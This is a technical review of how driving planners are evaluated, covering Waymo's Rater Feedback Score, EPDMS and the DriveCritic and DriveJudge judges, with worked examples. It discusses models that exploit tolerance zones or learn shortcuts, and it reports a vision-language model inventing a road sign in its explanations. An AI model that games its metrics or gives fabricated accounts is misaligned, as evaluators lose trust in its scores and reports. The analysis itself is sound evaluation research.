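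Here $s_{\text{rater}}$ is the human rating, $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ are the lengthwise and sideways errors, and $\tau_{\text{lng}}$ and $\tau_{\text{lat}}$ are the tolerances. The score depends on $r$, the larger of the two ratios.

Suppose a car is travelling faster than 11 metres per second and its planned path has no lengthwise error relative to a path rated 10. At three seconds, the planned path is 0.8 metres too far to one side, within the 1-metre tolerance, so it scores 10. At five seconds, it is 2.7 metres off, which is 1.5 times the tolerance of 1.8 metres, so it scores $10 \times 0.1^{0.5}$, or about 3.2. The average is about 6.6.

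A sideways error of 1.8 metres at five seconds carries no penalty, but an error of 2.5 metres cuts a score of 10 to 4. A 1.8-metre-wide car that should be in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane could therefore be almost a metre over the line at five seconds and still get full marks. Nothing between the two moments affects the score, so a path that clips a kerb at four seconds loses no points if it is back in place a second later.

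The final score averages the results within each of the 11 scene types and then across the types. A path that strays far from all three rated paths still scores at least 4, the floor Waymo sets. A model that scores 10 in two-thirds of scenes and 4 in the rest therefore averages 8, the same as a model that always follows a path rated 8. In the scenes where it scores 4, the first model could be driving dangerously, or sensibly in ways that nobody rated.

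### Where the floor of 4 applies

Descriptions of the floor differ. Xu and colleagues average the scores at three and five seconds, then raise the result to 4 if it is lower. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *NTR*, apply the floor at each moment before averaging, and only outside the tolerance zones. Waymo's contest page also restricts the floor to paths outside the zones, but doesn't specify whether it comes before or after averaging. The table's second column follows Xu and colleagues, and the third follows the description in *NTR*.

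| Planned path | Floor after averaging | Floor at each moment, outside the zones only |
|---|---|---|
| The worked case: 0.8 m off a path rated 10, then 2.7 m off | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| 0.8 m off a path rated 10, then 5.4 m off | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| Exactly follows a path rated 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Applying the floor at each moment hides how badly a path goes wrong after three seconds, because being 2.7 metres off lowers the score as much as being 5.4 metres off. And because the floor applies only to paths outside the zones, a model that copies a path rated 2 gets 2, while one that goes somewhere no rater considered gets 4, even if it turns right when all three rated paths turn left.

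The sources also differ on which rated path counts. Xu and colleagues take the highest score that any of the three paths would give, whereas Waymo uses the closest path, as do Li and colleagues. If a planned path is within tolerance of both a path rated 10, 0.9 metres away, and a path rated 5, 0.2 metres away, the first method gives 10 and the second gives 5. *MTR-VP* (Keskar, Trivedi and Greer, 2025) prints another version of the decay formula, in which the penalty starts at an error of 0.5 and stops growing at 1.5.

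These differences affect scores that developers calculate themselves on the validation scenes, but not the official ranking, because Waymo's server scores every test submission the same way. Anyone comparing developers' own scores should check that the same code produced them.

### Comparison with average displacement error

Xu and colleagues plotted the Rater Feedback Score against average displacement error (ADE) for 19 submissions and found only a mild relationship. WayNet had an ADE of 2.8 metres, among the best, but a much lower Rater Feedback Score than most. HMVLM had a worse ADE than many others but ranked near the top on ratings. Waymo measures ADE on this leaderboard from the highest-rated path instead of the recorded one, so unusual choices by the recorded driver don't fully explain the disagreement.

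Li and colleagues list both measures for a range of models. This selection includes the clearest disagreements.

| Model | Rater Feedback Score (higher is better) | ADE over 5 s (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RAP | 8.04 | 2.65 m |
| Poutine | 7.99 | 2.74 m |
| FROST-Drive | 7.86 | 3.57 m |
| HMVLM | 7.74 | 3.07 m |
| AutoVLA | 7.56 | 2.96 m |
| Waymo's baseline | 7.53 | 3.02 m |
| DrivePI | 7.52 | 2.91 m |

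FROST-Drive has the largest error in the table but the third-highest rating score, and DrivePI has the lowest rating score despite a fairly small error. RAP and Poutine do best on both. The choice of measure therefore matters most for models in the middle of the ranking.

A disagreement between two scores doesn't show which is right. Waymo offers some evidence in the supplement to the paper's conference version, *WOD-E2E* (2026). Researchers made a simulated car follow each rated path while the surrounding traffic reacted, and measured collisions, progress, leaving the road and similar outcomes. The path that people rated highest was also the best in simulation 82% of the time. The path with the best ADE score was the best in simulation 51% of the time, compared with about 33% for a random choice among three.

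This supports the raters' judgement of the three paths they saw. A model's score also depends on the tolerance zones, which weren't tested because the car drove exactly the paths that people had rated. Reactive traffic may also have hidden some bad driving. If the car fails to give way and the simulated cyclist brakes, the results show no collision.

A model by Keskar and colleagues scored 7.343 on the test set with camera images and 7.341 with blank ones. It was planning from the car's recent motion and the route instruction, yet it came within 0.2 points of Waymo's baseline. The choice of critical moments may have raised its score, since the car has usually begun to brake or steer by then. A score above 7 therefore doesn't prove that a model has noticed the hazard. Any evaluator can easily check whether a model relies on the camera images by replacing them with blank ones.

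### The best scores in late 2026

Waymo is holding no formal contest in 2026 but is keeping the leaderboards open, according to its *Challenges* page. As of late October, the best published result on the hidden test set was 8.135, which Seo and Joa (2026) reported in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*. They used Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before planning a path, and added a controller that adjusts how strongly the reasoning influences the plan. The next best results were 8.079 for DriveMA-4B, 8.046 for an ensemble of two NTR models, and 8.043 for RAP.

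These differences are small. Li and colleagues trained the same NTR model twice with different random seeds and got 7.998 and 7.945. That gap of 0.054 is almost as large as the 0.056 between first and second place. If every scene carried equal weight, raising about 14 of the 1,505 test scenes from the floor of 4 to a perfect 10 would be enough to produce a lead of 0.056.

The score may also be becoming less useful for comparing models with people. *Poutine* (2025) describes a model of the same name whose base version scored 8.12 on the validation scenes, nearly matching the recorded drives. Those drives score well below 10, either because raters found fault with them or because they lay outside the zones of the best-rated paths. If the score measures driving quality accurately, Poutine's base version drives almost as well as the people and Waymo systems that made the recordings.

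### Perfect scores for questionable paths

A critique published in June 2026 disputes that conclusion. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, show three planned paths that scored 10 and that they consider dangerous:

- A cyclist is approaching from the left. The recorded car gives way, but the model's path does not, and neither does the rated path that earned it 10 points.
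- The recorded car waits at a junction for the full five seconds. The path rated 10 creeps into the junction, as does RAP's plan, which could put the car in the way of crossing traffic.
- The recorded path and the path rated 10 both turn left into the correct side of the road. A plan from VMA, the researchers' own model, heads for the road edge but still scores 10.

The left turn shows a fault in the matching rule, because a bad path received the same score as the good path the raters had approved. The rule uses a rectangular zone, which fits a bend poorly. On a curve with a radius of 12 metres and at an initial speed of 5 metres per second, the front outer corner of the five-second zone lies about 2.1 metres outside the rated path if the rectangle points in the direction of travel. That corner could easily be past the edge of the road.

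In the other two cases, groups of people disagree with each other. Waymo's raters could see the map, the tracked road users and how the scene ended, and they rated going ahead a 10. Sun and colleagues treat the recorded drive as the expert reference and conclude that the raters missed a danger. If the cyclist had already stopped, the raters may have been right about what happened, but a driver who could not yet know that should still have given way.

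### Counting added threats

Sun and colleagues propose a different question for annotators. Shown the planned path and the recorded path over the same camera images, annotators decide whether the plan introduces a threat that the recorded path does not. They may also answer that they are unsure. A team of AI agents then assigns confirmed threats to 32 categories based on California's driver handbook, and people review the cases the agents can't settle. The resulting measure is the no additional threat rate (NATR):

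$$\mathrm{NATR} = 1 - \frac{\text{scenes with at least one added threat}}{\text{all scenes}}$$

Sun and colleagues tested three models on 151 of Waymo's validation scenes. They built their own version of Poutine because its developers had not released their code.

| Model | ADE over 5 s | Scenes with no added threat | Scenes with no added collision threat | Scenes with no added quality fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
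| Poutine (rebuilt) | 2.44 m | 35% | 83% | 67% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 47% | 84% | 72% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 49% | 91% | 71% |

Poutine came closest to the recorded paths but added a threat in 65% of scenes, the most of the three models. RAP strayed furthest from the recorded paths and added threats in the fewest scenes. The Rater Feedback Score is better than ADE for comparing the models, since Poutine also scores lowest on it, with 7.89 for the rebuilt version against about 8.04 for RAP and 8.06 for VMA. It does worse on individual scenes, where 40% of those with the highest scores still contained an added threat.

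The 65% figure is easy to misread because "threat" covers a wide range of faults. About a third of Poutine's scenes had a quality fault, such as crawling along or drifting sideways for no visible reason. Added collision threats appeared in 17%, which is still alarming for a model that nearly matches the recorded drives on ratings.

Sun and colleagues interpret the low rates as a large gap between models and human driving. But the comparison favors the recorded drive, which scores 100% by definition because it is the reference. A model loses marks wherever it is worse than the recorded driver but gains none for being safer. A fair measure of the gap would also score a second competent driver's path by the same process. That driver would surely add some threats too, and their score would show how much of the models' shortfall, from 100% to between 51% and 65%, is ordinary variation between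 drivers.

The choice of scenes also reduces the benefit of using ratings. Sun and colleagues removed scenes where the future was obviously uncertain, the recorded car held a steady speed, or the paths could not be drawn accurately on the images. This makes labelling more reliable, but uncertain scenes are where several plans may be reasonable, and allowing for several plans is the main reason to rate three paths instead of comparing with one.

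Another argument against the Rater Feedback Score is that the scenes it rates as hardest differ between models. Sun and colleagues compared the 10% of scenes in which Poutine scored worst with the 10% in which RAP did, and found that only 25% were the same. The overlap was 56% with ADE and 73% with added threats. The 73% isn't directly comparable with the other two figures, because annotators flagged 80 scenes for Poutine and 63 for RAP, about half of the total, so a large overlap would occur by chance. When the researchers compared the worst half of the scenes by Rater Feedback Score instead, the overlap rose to 70%. The 25% is also based on a small sample, with four shared scenes out of 16.

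### Agreement between annotators

Five people labelled Poutine's plans, three of them researchers on the project. The researchers gave matching labels in 79% of scenes, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. Like Cohen's kappa, this statistic corrects for chance agreement, but it works for more than two people. The other two annotators were less consistent and had trouble using a line drawn on a photograph to work out how a car would move.

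Annotators sometimes disagreed because they read the scene differently. When a plan drifted left, some saw no danger because they thought the road was one-way. Others missed small movements towards traffic cones or over a double yellow line because they had not used the magnifier. They spent about five to seven seconds labelling each scene, so they could easily miss details.

A kappa of 0.71 is good for a judgement this open-ended, but part of the agreement came from training. Only one of the three researchers knew the full list of threats beforehand. The other two were at first about as inconsistent as the outsiders, and improved after the team added more examples to the instructions. The kappa also excludes scenes marked as unsure. The result shows that people can learn to apply this definition of a threat consistently, but finding out whether most drivers share it would require asking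 drivers who had not studied the examples.

The Rater Feedback Score has the same problem, though less visibly. It gives each path a single number, so a path that every rater would give 8 looks the same as one that half would give 10 and half would give 6. Publishing several independent ratings per path would let evaluators see how closely people agree, and so how large a difference between two models must be to take seriously.

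### Training a model on the score

Developers can use a score to train a model as well as to grade it. Poutine is a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and answers in text, and it writes its planned path as a series of numbers. Its developers first trained it to imitate 83 hours of ordinary driving and 11 hours of Waymo's rare scenes. They then used the Rater Feedback Score as the reward for reinforcement learning on fewer than 500 of the rated validation scenes. In this stage, the model produces several paths for each scene and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. The final model scored 7.99 on the test set and won the 2025 contest.

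Xu and colleagues conclude that this kind of training works best when the reward matches the evaluation measure. They contrast Poutine with AutoVLA, which used ADE as its reward, gained less from the training and scored 7.56. The two models also learned from different data and wrote out their reasoning differently, so the reward may explain only part of the gap. Sun and colleagues say their rebuilt Poutine, which scored 7.89, matches the base version's test result. By that estimate, training on the ratings added about 0.1.

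This reward gives a model no reason to prefer one path over another when both get the same score. Suppose a path rated 10 passes a cyclist at more than 11 metres per second, with a gap of 1.2 metres at the three-second mark. A path 0.9 metres closer is still inside the tolerance zone and also scores 10, although it leaves only 30 centimetres. The floor of 4 causes a similar problem at the low end. If all the paths a model tries for a scene score 4, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from that scene even if one path brakes sensibly and another leaves the road.

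We can't tell from Sun and colleagues' 65% whether training on the score made Poutine dangerous, because the version they tested matches the model before it was trained on ratings. To find out, researchers would have to count added threats in the same model before and after that training.

Seo and Joa's results show that such training can fail to carry over to new scenes. They used 120 rated validation scenes for training and kept 358 for testing. The unmodified Alpamayo model scored 8.236 on the test scenes. Adding a small controller, which left the model unchanged, raised the score to 8.303, while fine-tuning the part of the model that generates paths lowered it to 8.191. A team without held-out scenes might have mistaken a higher score on its training scenes for progress.

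In a closed-loop simulator, a controller built in the same way raised the number of scenes Alpamayo passed from 252 to 262 out of 300 and cut its at-fault collisions from 13 to 7. This is evidence that the technique can improve driving. However, the researchers trained this controller to reduce displacement from recorded paths and did not train it on human ratings, so the results don't show whether a higher Rater Feedback Score would bring the same benefit.

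A higher score is more convincing when a measure that was not the training target also improves. Li and colleagues compared NTR with a matched model that lacked only their new training method. With the method, the Rater Feedback Score rose from 7.71 to 8.00, and ADE fell from 3.07 to 2.76 metres. Both models learned to rank their candidate paths using targets based on the Rater Feedback Score, so this shared training cannot explain the difference. However, Li and colleagues say that the model's safety when it is actually driving in rare situations has yet to be established.

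The most direct way to check a model trained on the score is to collect new ratings. Raters can compare the paths the model planned before and after training, without knowing which is which and with the video stopped at the critical moment. They should see the scenes in which the score rose most and a random sample of the rest. If the model has learned to exploit the tolerance zones, this will show in the first group.

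## Checking automatic driving scores against human judgement

Collecting new human ratings after every change to a model is slow and expensive, so developers want an automatic score to use instead. Some scores apply fixed rules to the planned path, while others come from a learned judge, a model trained to predict how people would rate the driving. Both kinds need to be checked against human ratings, and a poor check can make a score look far better or worse than it is.

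### How EPDMS combines its rules

The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS) is one of the most widely used rule-based scores. It builds on an earlier score from *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark based on recorded driving. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, set out the official version. A program moves the car along its planned path for four seconds and calculates nine subscores between 0 and 1 from the map and the positions of other road users. It multiplies the four penalties, $p_1$ to $p_4$, and takes a weighted average of the five quality terms:

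$$\mathrm{EPDMS} = p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4 \times \frac{5\,s_{\text{progress}} + 5\,s_{\text{time to collision}} + 2\,s_{\text{lane}} + 2\,s_{\text{comfort 1}} + 2\,s_{\text{comfort 2}}}{16}$$

The penalties cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and ignoring traffic lights. Because they multiply, a path that leaves the drivable area scores zero however smooth it is. A high score on one quality term can offset a low score on another.

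*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how two of the quality terms work. Lane keeping is 0 if the car stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds, and 1 otherwise. Progress is the distance the car covers divided by the distance a rule-based planner would cover in the same scene, capped at 1.

Suppose a driver moves a metre to the left for three seconds to pass a stopped delivery van, and does everything else perfectly. The lane-keeping score falls to 0, and the total is 14/16, or 0.875. A path that stays in the lane and slows behind the van would have to lose 40% of its progress to score that low. If it loses only 30%, it scores 0.906 and ranks above the driver who passed the van.

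### Why recorded drivers score only 0.90

The drivers in these recordings were trained operators, so Song and colleagues expected the drivers' paths to get nearly perfect scores if EPDMS matched expert judgement. The paths averaged 0.90 on the benchmark's test scenes. The last column of the table gives estimates of how much each subscore contributes to the shortfall, based on the official weights.

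| Subscore | How it enters the total | Recorded drivers' average | Loss in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, drivable area, direction | Multiplied | 1.00 each | 0 |
| Traffic lights | Multiplied | 0.97 | 0.028 |
| Progress | Weight 5 | 0.87 | 0.041 |
| Time to collision | Weight 5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Lane keeping | Weight 2 | 0.87 | 0.016 |
| Comfort (two checks) | Weight 2 each | 0.98 and 0.90 | 0.015 |

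Progress and lane keeping have the lowest averages and together account for more than half of the lost points. In the low-scoring scenes, Song and colleagues found drivers who had sensibly edged out of their lane or held back. Traffic lights lower the total score more than lane keeping does, despite an average of 0.97, because a violation reduces the whole score for that scene to zero. Some of those violations may be labelling errors.

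The official score partly corrects for this by ignoring a model's violation if the recorded driver broke the same rule in that scene. This filter would cancel every violation in the recorded path itself, so the 0.90 evidently comes from a version without it. With the filter, a model that passes the van avoids a penalty only if the recorded driver also passed it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can also hide real failures, since human driving is not always a gold standard for safety. For example, if the recorded driver cut a corner through the oncoming lane, a model can do the same without penalty.

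### How DriveCritic's pairs were built

To compare automatic scores with human preferences, Song and colleagues assembled 5,730 pairs of paths. Each pair contains the recorded human path and an alternative from a fixed library of manoeuvres. They chose two kinds of scene in which they expected EPDMS to go wrong:

- In 3,289 lane pairs, one path leaves its lane and makes good progress, while the other keeps to its lane and makes at least 0.2 less progress. Sometimes the human drove the path that leaves the lane, and sometimes the other one.
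- In 2,441 progress pairs, the recorded path has a progress score of 0.75 or less, and the alternative scores at least 0.2 higher. All the other subscores are perfect.

The paper's main author labelled all 1,166 test pairs, following a guideline that the team refined along the way, and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous. The team did not measure whether a second person would have given the same labels, and they list this as a limitation.

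The 4,564 training pairs have weaker labels. The researchers assumed that people would prefer the human path in the 2,626 lane pairs. GPT-5 labelled the 1,938 progress pairs, using instructions distilled from the author's guideline. With those instructions, GPT-5 matched 82% of the author's labels on the progress pairs in the test set.

The learned judge, also called DriveCritic, is a vision-language model. Its inputs are three camera views, an overhead map showing each path, the car's speed and acceleration, and both paths' scores for progress and lane keeping. The researchers first trained it on explanations GPT-5 wrote for 1,100 pairs, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for matching the labels.

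| Method | Test labels matched |
|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% |
| GPT-5, without training on the pairs | 55.2% |
| Image classifier trained on the pairs | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% |

The result for EPDMS is below chance because of how the researchers chose the pairs. In every progress pair, the alternative makes more progress and is otherwise perfect, so EPDMS always ranks it higher. The author preferred the human path in 304 of the 503 progress pairs in the test set, and EPDMS got all of those wrong. The 41.4% therefore comes from hard cases and is weak evidence of how often EPDMS would agree with people on ordinary driving.

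### A simple rule that matches 78%

The author also preferred the human path in 608 of the 663 lane pairs. A program that always picked the recorded human path would therefore match 912 of the 1,166 labels (608 + 304), or 78.2%. DriveCritic matched about 886, or 76.0%.

DriveCritic still has some value. It isn't told which path a human drove, so it can't simply apply the rule, yet it does much better than the 50% match expected from random guessing. It can also compare two paths that no human drove, for which the rule gives no answer.

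The baseline shows that a judge could do well on this test by recognising human paths, without understanding why one path suits the scene better. In the progress pairs, the human path is always the one with less progress, and the judge receives the progress scores. Always picking the lower score would match 60.4% of those labels. The scores also identify the human path in some lane pairs. Every human path that left its lane had a progress score of at least 0.88, so a path outside the lane with a lower score must come from the library. Recorded paths may also have a recognisable shape. The training encourages this shortcut, because the assumed labels reward the judge for picking the human path in every lane pair.

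A judge could also score 76% overall while doing poorly on one kind of pair. For example, if it picked the human path in every lane pair, it would need to match only 278 of the 503 progress pairs (55%), fewer than it would match by always choosing the slower path.

Song and colleagues also tested DriveCritic with the order of the two paths swapped. It chose the same path both times in 81.8% of pairs, and its accuracy was 76.0% in one order and 76.5% in the other. In the remaining 18.2% of pairs, its choice changed, so it matched the label in exactly one order. It therefore matched the label in both orders in only about 67% of pairs. Evaluators can report this stricter figure without collecting new labels.

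### DriveJudge and the choice of rules

In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked annotators about one clip at a time instead of a pair: "Does the driving behavior follow reasonable driving practices under the current scene context?" This is close to asking whether an informed observer would find the driving sensible. The annotators judged recorded human driving, mostly from scenes where it had scored poorly on the rules. The dataset has 33,577 two-second clips, of which 15.3% are failures. The test set has 1,083 clips, of which 23.3% are failures.

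DriveJudge leaves the measuring to fixed rules and uses a vision-language model to decide which rules apply. The model looks at four frames and marks each of seven criteria as useful or questionable for that scene. A program then calculates EPDMS-style subscores and drops the questionable ones. If $g_m$ is 1 for a rule that applies and 0 for one that doesn't, the score is

$$S = \prod_{m \in \text{penalties}} \bigl(g_m s_m + 1 - g_m\bigr) \times \frac{\sum_{m \in \text{quality}} g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_{m \in \text{quality}} g_m w_m}$$

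where $s_m$ is a subscore and $w_m$ its weight. A penalty that doesn't apply becomes a factor of 1, and a quality term that doesn't apply drops out of the average. In one test clip, a car moves into the opposite lane to get around a construction zone. EPDMS penalises it heavily, while DriveJudge gives it a score of 1.

Sun and colleagues worked out the training targets from the annotators' answers. They treated a rule as irrelevant to a scene if the clip scored low on it but annotators called the clip reasonable, and treated all other rules as relevant.

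This design lets an engineer see which rules produced a score. But DriveJudge can only lower a score for faults that its seven rules measure, and none of them covers traffic lights. The annotators marked a clip of a car driving straight through a red light as a failure, yet a car that does this smoothly, in its lane and without coming close to anyone would score well. Even when the researchers used the annotators' answers to choose the rules for each clip, the scores matched only 93.8% of the labels.

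DriveJudge also barely changes the ranking of driving models. The eight versions of recent planners listed in the paper score between 0.82 and 0.87 on EPDMS and between 0.88 and 0.92 on DriveJudge. The order is the same except that two neighbours, 0.001 apart on DriveJudge, swap places. Sun and colleagues take the higher scores as a sign that EPDMS underrates modern planners. That may be true, but dropping rules that a path has failed raises the path's score even if those rules should have applied.

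### Accuracy when most driving is reasonable

The main result is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen reasonable clip gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(S_{\text{reasonable}} > S_{\text{failure}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S_{\text{reasonable}} = S_{\text{failure}})$$

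Random scores give 50%. EPDMS reached 57.7%, and the larger version of DriveJudge reached 78.9%.

Accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on the pass mark, so the researchers calculated it with pass marks of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Since 23.3% of the test clips are failures, a program that always answered "reasonable" would be 76.7% accurate. The last column shows average precision for finding failures, which for random scores equals the share of failures.

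| Method | Accuracy | AUC | Average precision on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "reasonable" | 76.7% | 50.0% | 23.3% |
| EPDMS | 44.0–66.9% | 57.7% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4, without training on the clips | 72.5–76.7% | 48.6% | 23.7% |
| DriveJudge | 80.9–84.0% | 78.9% | 59.0% |

Always answering "reasonable" would be 76.7% accurate. DriveJudge is 4 to 7 points more accurate than this baseline, a much smaller margin than its lead over 50%. Although GPT-5.4 reached 76.7% accuracy at its best, that only matched the baseline, and its AUC shows that it ranked reasonable clips above failures no better than chance. EPDMS was less accurate than the baseline at every pass mark, but its AUC shows that its scores distinguish reasonable clips from failures slightly better than GPT-5.4's.

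Accuracy doesn't show how many failures a judge catches. The test set contains about 252 failures, and an accuracy of 84% means about 173 mistakes. The judge would have caught only 79 failures if all 173 mistakes were missed failures, but 165 if 86 of them were false alarms. DriveJudge's average precision of 59%, compared with 26% for EPDMS, is stronger evidence that it can find failures.

The trivial baseline of always answering "reasonable" becomes more accurate as failures become rarer. It would be 84.7% accurate at the full dataset's 15.3% failure rate, and 99% accurate in driving with one failure per hundred clips. A judge's accuracy would also change with the share of failures, so accuracy figures from test sets with different shares aren't comparable.

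### Why average displacement error wins on preferences

Average displacement error (ADE) can't measure the quality of recorded human driving, because the recorded path is also the reference path. The error is zero whether the driver gave way properly or ran a red light. Sun and colleagues therefore mark ADE as not applicable in the test of reasonable driving.

They also tested how well each method predicts preferences, using a reduced version of DriveCritic's test set with 862 pairs. ADE matched 70.5% of the labels and EPDMS only 56.5%. Every pair contains the human driver's recorded path, which has an error of zero, so ADE always picks it. ADE's score is therefore the share of pairs in which the recorded path was preferred, and it doesn't measure how well ADE would compare two paths planned by models.

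On the reduced set, DriveCritic matched 76.3% of these labels and DriveJudge 82.8%, while the rule matched 70.5%. The rule would have matched 78.2% of the original 1,166 pairs, and its score fell because of which pairs the researchers removed. They say they checked the pairs by hand and took out ambiguous ones, such as a choice between creeping forward and staying still.

The published figures suggest that the removal was one-sided. ADE's 70.5% corresponds to 608 wins and 254 losses for the human path, compared with 912 wins and 254 losses in the original set. If the labels stayed the same, the author had preferred the human path in all 304 removed pairs. The human path had also won exactly 304 progress pairs in the original set, along with 608 lane pairs. EPDMS got all 304 progress pairs wrong, so removing them would explain why it matched almost the same number of labels before and after,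 about 483 and 487.

The paper doesn't describe this pattern, so it is an inference. If it is right, the faster path is labelled as better in every remaining progress pair, and those pairs can no longer test whether a judge can detect a good reason to hold back. DriveJudge's lead over DriveCritic would then partly reflect labels that favour progress. The researchers filtered the training pairs for the same reason, cutting them from 4,564 to 3,597.

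After learning only from the labels for reasonable driving, the smaller version of DriveJudge matched 58.8% of human preferences. Reinforcement learning on preference pairs raised this to 80.6%. Learning which rules matter in human driving evidently did little to teach the model which of two paths people preferred, so a judge that passes one of these tests may still fail the other.

### Validating a judge

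An evaluator first has to decide what the raters should judge. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, Betschinske and Peters (2025) distinguish three meanings of a "required" automatic emergency braking intervention: one that the user expects, one that the level of danger justifies, and one without which a crash would happen. These can give different answers for the same event, since a driver might welcome braking that turns out to have been unnecessary. Raters also need to know what the car was reacting to. Otherwise, if the scene looked dangerous for another reason, they may approve of braking for an object that doesn't exist.

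At least three people who didn't develop the judge should then rate the same clips independently. The video should stop at the moment of decision, and the raters and the judge should not be told which path was recorded. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that showing a model the recorded path can distort its reasoning. When a vision-language model was shown the recorded future path before it explained what the car should do, human raters found severe fabrications in 50% of its explanations, compared with 29% when the path was hidden. One explanation cited a nonexistent road sign requiring a turn. DriveCritic's training carries a similar risk, since GPT-5 was given the preferred answer before it wrote the explanations.

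The evaluator should publish how often the raters agree, corrected for chance, because this indicates how closely an automatic judge is likely to match any one of them. The evaluator should also say how the raters learned the task, since training can raise agreement.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a way to decide whether a judge can replace a human rater. It needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 examples. The evaluator leaves out one rater at a time and checks, example by example, whether the judge or the missing rater agrees better with the others. Let $\rho_j^{f}$ be the share of examples on which the judge does at least as well as rater $j$, and $\rho_j^{h}$ the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. The judge wins against that rater if a statistical test supports

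$$\rho_j^{f} > \rho_j^{h} - \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge being cheaper than a person. After a correction for running several tests, the judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

When failures are rare, an automatic judge can do well on this comparison by always answering "reasonable". Suppose 5% of clips are failures and each rater independently gets 10% of clips wrong. The judge would then agree with any given rater on 86% of clips, while two raters would agree with each other on only 82%. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified procedure for unbalanced labels like these.

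The evaluator should run trivial baselines on the same clips. For single clips, the baseline is to give the most common answer every time. For pairs, useful baselines include always choosing the recorded path, always choosing the slower path, always choosing the faster path, and always choosing the path shown first. The test set should also include pairs in which neither path was recorded, and pairs in which the recorded driver made a mistake. Anyone who removes ambiguous pairs should publish the results with and without those pairs, and the number removed for each label.

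Evaluators should report failure detection separately, giving both the share of failures the judge catches and the share of its alarms that are correct. A random sample of 100 clips with a 5% failure rate would contain only about five failures, too few to measure detection well. With 100 failures, a detection rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Evaluators can deliberately add failures to reach that number, as long as they also report how common failures are in ordinary driving. Breaking the results down by type of failure also helps, and would have exposed the missing traffic-light rule in DriveJudge.

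The last check is whether models that score well also drive well in closed loop. Neither DriveCritic nor DriveJudge has had this test, but EPDMS and its predecessor have. Cao and colleagues scored 83 planners on the original scene, then on scenes from nearby positions that each planner might have reached four seconds later. This two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with closed-loop results, compared with 0.83 for the original scene alone and almost none for ADE. However, the researchers left out the checks for lane keeping, traffic lights and one kind of comfort because the simulator didn't support them, so the result doesn't show whether the lane-keeping rule that DriveCritic's developers object to helps predict closed-loop driving.

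Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight planners tested on both NAVSIM and a closed-loop simulator. The predecessor of EPDMS ranked the planners much as the simulator did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Of its components, progress was the best single predictor, at 0.83. Collision avoidance reached only 0.45, partly because all eight planners scored nearly the same on it. These figures are rough because there were so few planners and closed-loop scores can vary by about five points between runs of the same model.

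One planner, SafeDrive, had the best results for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time to collision. It ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in the simulator, and Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulator's penalties for driving too slowly. Closed-loop scores also depend on rules that somebody chose, and raters might think that some of SafeDrive's caution was justified. When a judge and a simulator rate a planner differently, the evaluator can show raters video of the relevant closed-loop runs, without naming the planner, and ask whether the car was sensibly careful or just slow.

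## Testing whether people can predict the car and know when to trust it

People can rate a model's paths highly and still be unable to predict what the car will do at the next junction. Researchers therefore have to test people directly, by asking them what they expect the car to do and checking whether they rely on it only in situations it can handle.

### Trust and warranted trust

*Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* gives a common definition of trust in automation: a person's confidence, based on past interactions, that the automation will act as they expect and to their benefit. That confidence can be mistaken. Trust is warranted when the car can handle the situation in which the person relies on it.

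*Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust* links over-trust to misuse, in which people rely on automation beyond its abilities, and under-trust to disuse, in which they refuse help that would have improved the result. One cruise ship ran aground after its crew trusted an automated navigation system that had been off course for about 24 hours. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

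A single score can hide both failures. Suppose a car meets 100 awkward situations, of which it would handle 90 and fail in 10.

| Supervisor | Steps in when the car would fail | Steps in needlessly | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never steps in | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90 |
| Steps in selectively | 8 of 10 | 12 of 90 | 86 |
| Always steps in | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 10 |

Suppose a car handles 90 of 100 situations correctly. A supervisor who never steps in can make more correct decisions overall than one who sometimes does, yet miss all ten failures. Average trust ratings can mislead in the same way. Someone who is 90% confident before every situation has the right average confidence but can't tell which ten situations to watch for. Evaluators should therefore report over-trust and under-trust as separate rates, and take into account that missed takeovers usually do more harm than needless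 ones.

### Two formulas for surprise

A person who can predict the car is rarely surprised by it. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues described two versions of surprise in words, and Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, give formulas for both. The first, surprisal, measures how improbable an outcome $x$ was under the observer's earlier beliefs $P$:

$$S(x) = -\ln P(x)$$

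The second, Bayesian surprise, measures how far new evidence $y$ shifts those beliefs. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the beliefs after the evidence and the beliefs before it:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_x P(x \mid y)\,\ln\frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x)}$$

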